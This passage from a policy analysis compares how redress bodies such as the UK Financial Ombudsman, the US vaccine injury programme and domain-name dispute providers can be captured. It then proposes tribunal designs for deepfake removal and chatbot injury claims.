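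Claims companies had caused much of the surge because free filing let them submit weak cases at little risk. In 2024/25 the service upheld 27 per cent of complaints from professional representatives and 37 per cent of those that customers brought themselves. Since April 2025 professional representatives have paid a £250 fee for each case after their first ten in a year, and they get most of the fee back if the customer wins.

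| Complaints received | April–June 2025 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Through a representative | 30,800 | 5,500 |
| Directly from customers | about 37,200 | about 48,100 |
| Representatives' share | 45% | 10% |

Complaints through representatives, including unpaid ones such as relatives, fell by more than four-fifths, while direct complaints rose by about 29 per cent, so the charge does not seem to have shut customers out. The Financial Ombudsman Service also found that the cases representatives still brought were more likely to succeed.

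The charge was not the only cause, though. Representatives still brought 45 per cent of complaints in the first three months after the charge began. Many of their cases concerned commission on car loans, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the industry, paused firms' handling of those complaints and planned a separate compensation scheme. That removed much of the claims companies' business at about the same time.

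Between October and December 2025 the service upheld 27 per cent of complaints, or 31 per cent without the car loan cases. That rate could mean that firms usually behave properly or that the ombudsman sides with them. In 2018 a television documentary showed poorly trained staff, some of whom seemed to favour banks, and an independent review that year found delays but no institutional bias. Having outsiders re-decide a sample of complaints would be a better test than the documentary or the review, but nobody has done it.

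Firms cannot choose another ombudsman, so they try to change the rules of the one they have. Banks complained for years that the service acted as a second regulator by applying its own idea of fairness to conduct that the FCA's rules allowed. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed that a firm that had followed those rules should normally be treated as having acted fairly, and that most customers should lose the right to complain after ten years. Professional Adviser's *FOS reveals next phase of reforms* (2026) reports later changes, including powers to dismiss certain cases and a new registration stage for complaints.

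These reforms could be a sensible correction or a success for the industry's lobbying. A predictable standard helps firms plan and speeds up decisions, but the FCA's rules were partly written with the industry's advice and cannot anticipate every unfair practice. Ministers also influence appointments. The FCA's board chose the ombudsman's new chair with the Treasury's approval (FCA, *Liam Coleman appointed as chair of the Financial Ombudsman Service*, 2026). Replacing the chair or changing the rules affects every complaint, whereas a firm that picks a friendly arbitration provider affects only the complaints against it.

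### The US vaccine injury programme

Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986, after lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the vaccine business. The program removes almost every choice that could lead to capture. A person injured by a covered vaccine files a petition at a federal court in Washington, and a judicial officer called a special master decides it. The government defends the case, and the manufacturer neither chooses the forum nor takes part. A tax on vaccines pays for the awards, at 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents.

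The programme helps claimants in two unusual ways. If an injury and its timing match an official table, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it. The programme also pays claimants' reasonable legal costs, even if they lose, as long as they had a reasonable basis for the claim and brought it in good faith. People with modest injuries can therefore find a lawyer. By 2025 about 28,000 people had filed petitions. The programme had compensated roughly 12,000 of them and paid out about $5 billion.

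The federal vaccine injury compensation programme has been much slower than Congress intended. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, found in 2014 that completed claims filed since 1999 had taken five and a half years on average, though thousands of long-running autism claims raised that figure. The law allows only eight special masters. Many petitions now concern injuries not listed in the programme's table, and those claimants must prove their case with medical experts against government lawyers. Congress has not raised the $250,000 limit on compensation for pain and suffering since 1986.

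The US health secretary can change the table by regulation, which leaves it open to political capture. In July 2025 the secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, said he would overhaul the programme. A secretary critical of vaccines could add injuries without good evidence, and one close to manufacturers could remove injuries that should stay.

A flat tax on each vaccine dose also gives manufacturers no reason to make a safer product, because careful and careless companies pay the same rate. That matters less for vaccines, which regulators test before approval, than it would for chatbots. Each AI developer's levy should therefore rise with the number of successful claims against it.

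The United States has a second programme, for Covid vaccines and other emergency measures, without these safeguards. Health department officials decide the claims, no court reviews their decisions, and the programme does not pay claimants' lawyers. By mid-2025 it had compensated only a few dozen of more than 13,000 Covid claims. It also requires stronger proof and has a shorter deadline, so we cannot attribute the difference between the programmes to the independent decision-maker alone.

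### Penalties for abusive claims

If Nominet's experts find that a complainant has acted in bad faith three times within two years, Nominet refuses its complaints for two years. This can deter a company that files constantly, but most abusive complainants will never reach the limit. Almost three-quarters of the UDRP complainants in Adjibi and colleagues' data filed only once.

Providers could require complainants to pay a refundable deposit, which would go to the respondent if the panel found that the complaint was brought in bad faith. Adjibi and colleagues estimate that a complainant with a lawyer spends about $4,600 on a case and that a domain holder with a lawyer spends $1,950. A deposit of $1,950 would raise the complainant's upfront spending by about 42 per cent. Only about one decision in 80 now includes a finding of bad faith by the complainant, so almost all complainants would get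 their deposit back. But panelists who already hesitate to make the finding might hesitate more if it cost the complainant money.

### Appeals and access to the courts

A losing party in a .uk case can appeal to three members of Nominet's Expert Review Group. Four of the 237 cases decided in 2024 (1.7 per cent) led to an appeal. Nominet told WIPO-ICA that this shows the system is working, because experts decide more carefully when they know that someone may review them. The price may also deter appeals. Nominet's *Dispute Resolution Service* lists a fee of £3,000 for an appeal, which is more than many domain names are worth. A full decision costs £750, and a summary decision costs £200 when the respondent has not answered.

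Appeals can change the outcome. The Ritz Hotel in London complained about a car service that had used ritzexecutivecars.co.uk for 15 years. The original expert found too little evidence of confusion, but the appeal panel ordered a transfer, as Domain Name Wire's *Cybersquatting dispute decision reversed on appeal* (2025) reports. The parties could not file new evidence, so the panel judged the same facts differently. An appeal decision is not always better than the original, and this one favoured the larger company.

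Nominet also tries to catch mistakes before decisions are published. A member of its review group reads every fully reasoned decision and sends the expert comments, which the expert need not accept. Nominet's *Expert Review Group* (2026) lists five members: three intellectual property lawyers, a retired civil servant and a telecoms consultant who has worked with consumer organisations. The last two make it less likely that the group will see every dispute as a trademark lawyer would. But the same five people also supply the appeal panels, so a losing party appeals to close colleagues of whoever reviewed the decision.

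Mueller objected that an appeal does nothing about forum shopping unless the respondent chooses where to appeal, and that giving respondents this choice would only add a second round of shopping. A single, separate appeal body would avoid that second round. He also warned that appeals would add cost and delay. The Financial Ombudsman Service reduces both by having a case handler give the first view. Either side can then ask an ombudsman for a final decision without paying more. A customer with a £300 complaint can use this process, but almost nobody would pay £3,000 to appeal over that amount.

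Access to the courts limits capture by letting claimants who distrust the system leave. A customer who rejects the ombudsman's decision can still sue the firm. The vaccine programme lets people withdraw and sue if the special master takes longer than 240 days, but leaving is less useful because a 2011 Supreme Court ruling bars claims that a vaccine's design was defective.

Courts can also correct the redress body, but companies can more easily afford to go to court. Norman (2026), in *FOS on the hook for millions in legal fees*, reports that the ombudsman owed leading banks well over £1 million in legal costs after losing in the High Court. The banks could spread that expense over thousands of complaints, while few customers could risk it for one.

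### Contracts, records and checks

ICANN has terminated registrars that broke its rules, but it cannot easily remove a provider as large as Forum. If cases were assigned to providers at random, ICANN could impose a milder penalty, such as halving a provider's share of new cases for six months. This would cost the provider money without disrupting anyone's dispute.

Regulators also need data. Most of WIPO-ICA's members opposed machine-readable decisions because of the burden, but that burden looks small. If a case manager spent five minutes per decision entering the parties, dates, panelist, type of case and result, the 8,476 decisions of 2025 would have taken about 700 hours, less than half of one full-time job. Without such records, Adjibi and colleagues had to label 290 decisions by hand to train and test their language model. WIPO, Forum, the Czech court and the Canadian centre all told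 the researchers that the providers do not track when registrars carry out decisions.

Where parties can choose their provider or panelist, law firms would also use open records to find the friendliest one. It is therefore safer to introduce rotation and random assignment before publishing detailed records.

Records can show unusual patterns but not whether the decisions were right. To check that, a regulator could pick 400 contested cases at random each year and have a new panelist from another provider decide each one without seeing the first result. At $1,000 per panelist, this would cost $400,000, about 3 per cent of the $12 million that complainants pay in a year.

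Suppose the original and new panelists disagreed in 60 of the 400 cases. If the provider had no bias compared with the others, about 30 of the original decisions in those cases would have favoured the complainant and 30 the respondent. A split of 40 to 20 or wider would arise by chance about one time in 70. The sample must include cases where the respondent never answered, because nobody appeals on behalf of those respondents. The check cannot detect a bias that all panelists share, so some of the new panelists should come from outside trademark law.

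### Which features block which routes

In the table, "reveals" means that a feature makes capture visible without preventing it, and a dash means that it has little effect.

| Feature | Providers competing for cases | Steering cases to chosen decision-makers | Dependence on a funder | Pressure on rules and appointments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment to providers | Blocks | Weakens | – | – |
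| One public body | Blocks | Weakens | – | Worsens |
| Provider chosen by registrars | Weakens | – | – | – |
| Rotation of decision-makers | Weakens | Blocks | – | – |
| Strike lists | – | Weakens only if both sides know the records | – | – |
| Three-member panels | Weakens | Weakens in contested cases | – | – |
| Levy fixed by law for several years | – | – | Weakens | – |
| Appeal to a separate body | Weakens | Weakens | – | – |
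| Access to court | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| Published data | Reveals | Reveals | – | – |
| Blind re-decision | Reveals | Reveals | Reveals | – |

The last column is the emptiest because none of these features does much to stop a company from lobbying the people who write the rules. The process for choosing those people therefore needs its own safeguards.

### A tribunal for deepfake removal

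Platforms would still remove intimate deepfakes on request, as American law already requires. A British tribunal could then hear disputes from people whose requests the platform refused and from posters who think the platform removed a lawful image.

1. A public office receives every case and gives it to the next adjudicator in rotation. The parties and the platform have no choice.
2. If the image looks intimate and the person it shows states that they did not consent, it stays hidden for up to seven days while the adjudicator decides. Alleged fakes of other kinds, including satire and political recordings, stay online until the decision.
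3. The platform sends the notice to the poster, who has five days to answer and can remain anonymous to the complainant.
4. One adjudicator decides most cases. Three decide if the poster answers and the material concerns a matter of public debate.
5. Platforms pay a levy based on their number of users. The tribunal's budget does not change with the number of removals it orders.
6. Organisations pay £250 for each case after their first ten in a year and get it back if they win. People complaining about images of themselves never pay.
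7. A separate group decides 400 random cases again each year, including cases in which the poster never answered.

Nominet's fees give a rough idea of the cost. At £200 for each unanswered case and £750 for each contested one, a tribunal that received 50,000 disputes a year, with the poster answering in a fifth of them, would cost 40,000 × £200 + 10,000 × £750 = £15.5 million a year, or £310 per dispute. This excludes the cost of larger panels and the yearly check.

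The weakest point is the decision about which images look intimate. If an adjudicator wrongly decided that a news photograph looked intimate, readers could lose access to it during the week when it mattered most. The tribunal should therefore restore an image as soon as the poster shows that it was misclassified, without waiting for the final decision. The tribunal would also have little power over anonymous websites abroad.

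### A tribunal for injury claims

Chatbot injuries need more investigation, so this design is based mostly on the ombudsman and the vaccine programme. It would handle claims of up to $50,000 and leave larger ones, including most claims over deaths, to the courts.

1. One public tribunal employs salaried adjudicators for a single long term, so they do not depend on anyone for reappointment. Software assigns cases at random.
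2. The law binds developers to take part, even when the injured person was not a customer.
3. The developer hands over the conversation and the relevant test results within 30 days. If it does not, the adjudicator presumes that the product was defective.
4. A table lists failures that create a presumption of cause, such as giving a self-harm method to a user the system had identified as a child. A committee without current employees of developers or claims firms revises it, and publishes its reasons and every submission it receives.
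5. A decision binds the developer if the claimant accepts it. A claimant who rejects it, or who waits more than 240 days, can go to court.
6. Developers pay a levy that Parliament or Congress fixes for five years at a time, plus $1,000 for each claim they lose. The surcharge goes into a general fund, because a tribunal that kept it would earn more by ruling against developers.
7. Claims firms pay $250 for each case after their first ten in a year and get it back only if the tribunal rules for their client.

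The last two rules remove most of the profit from weak claims. In the earlier example of a $5,000 claim with a 5 per cent chance of success, the developer pays no case fee if it wins, so it expects to pay about $250 in awards and $50 in surcharges, plus its own legal costs, instead of $750. A claims firm that takes 30 per cent of the award expects to earn $75 (5 per cent of $1,500) and lose $237.50 in fees (95 per cent of $250). It breaks even only when the chance of winning reaches about 14 per cent.

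The fee could also discourage firms from taking difficult but honest cases. Claimants could still file for free themselves, and the tribunal could waive the fee when an adjudicator found that a losing claim had a reasonable basis. The vaccine programme applies a similar test when it pays the lawyers of people who lose.

Running the tribunal would cost more than deciding domain name cases on paper. At $1,500 a claim, 10,000 claims a year would cost $15 million, or 0.15 per cent of revenue for developers that together earn $10 billion. Fees for medical experts could raise that figure much higher if most injuries fell outside the table, as they now do in the vaccine programme. Developers would then have a strong reason to keep the table short, and claims firms would have a strong reason to lengthen it, so the committee that writes it would need more protection from lobbying than the adjudicators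 who apply it.
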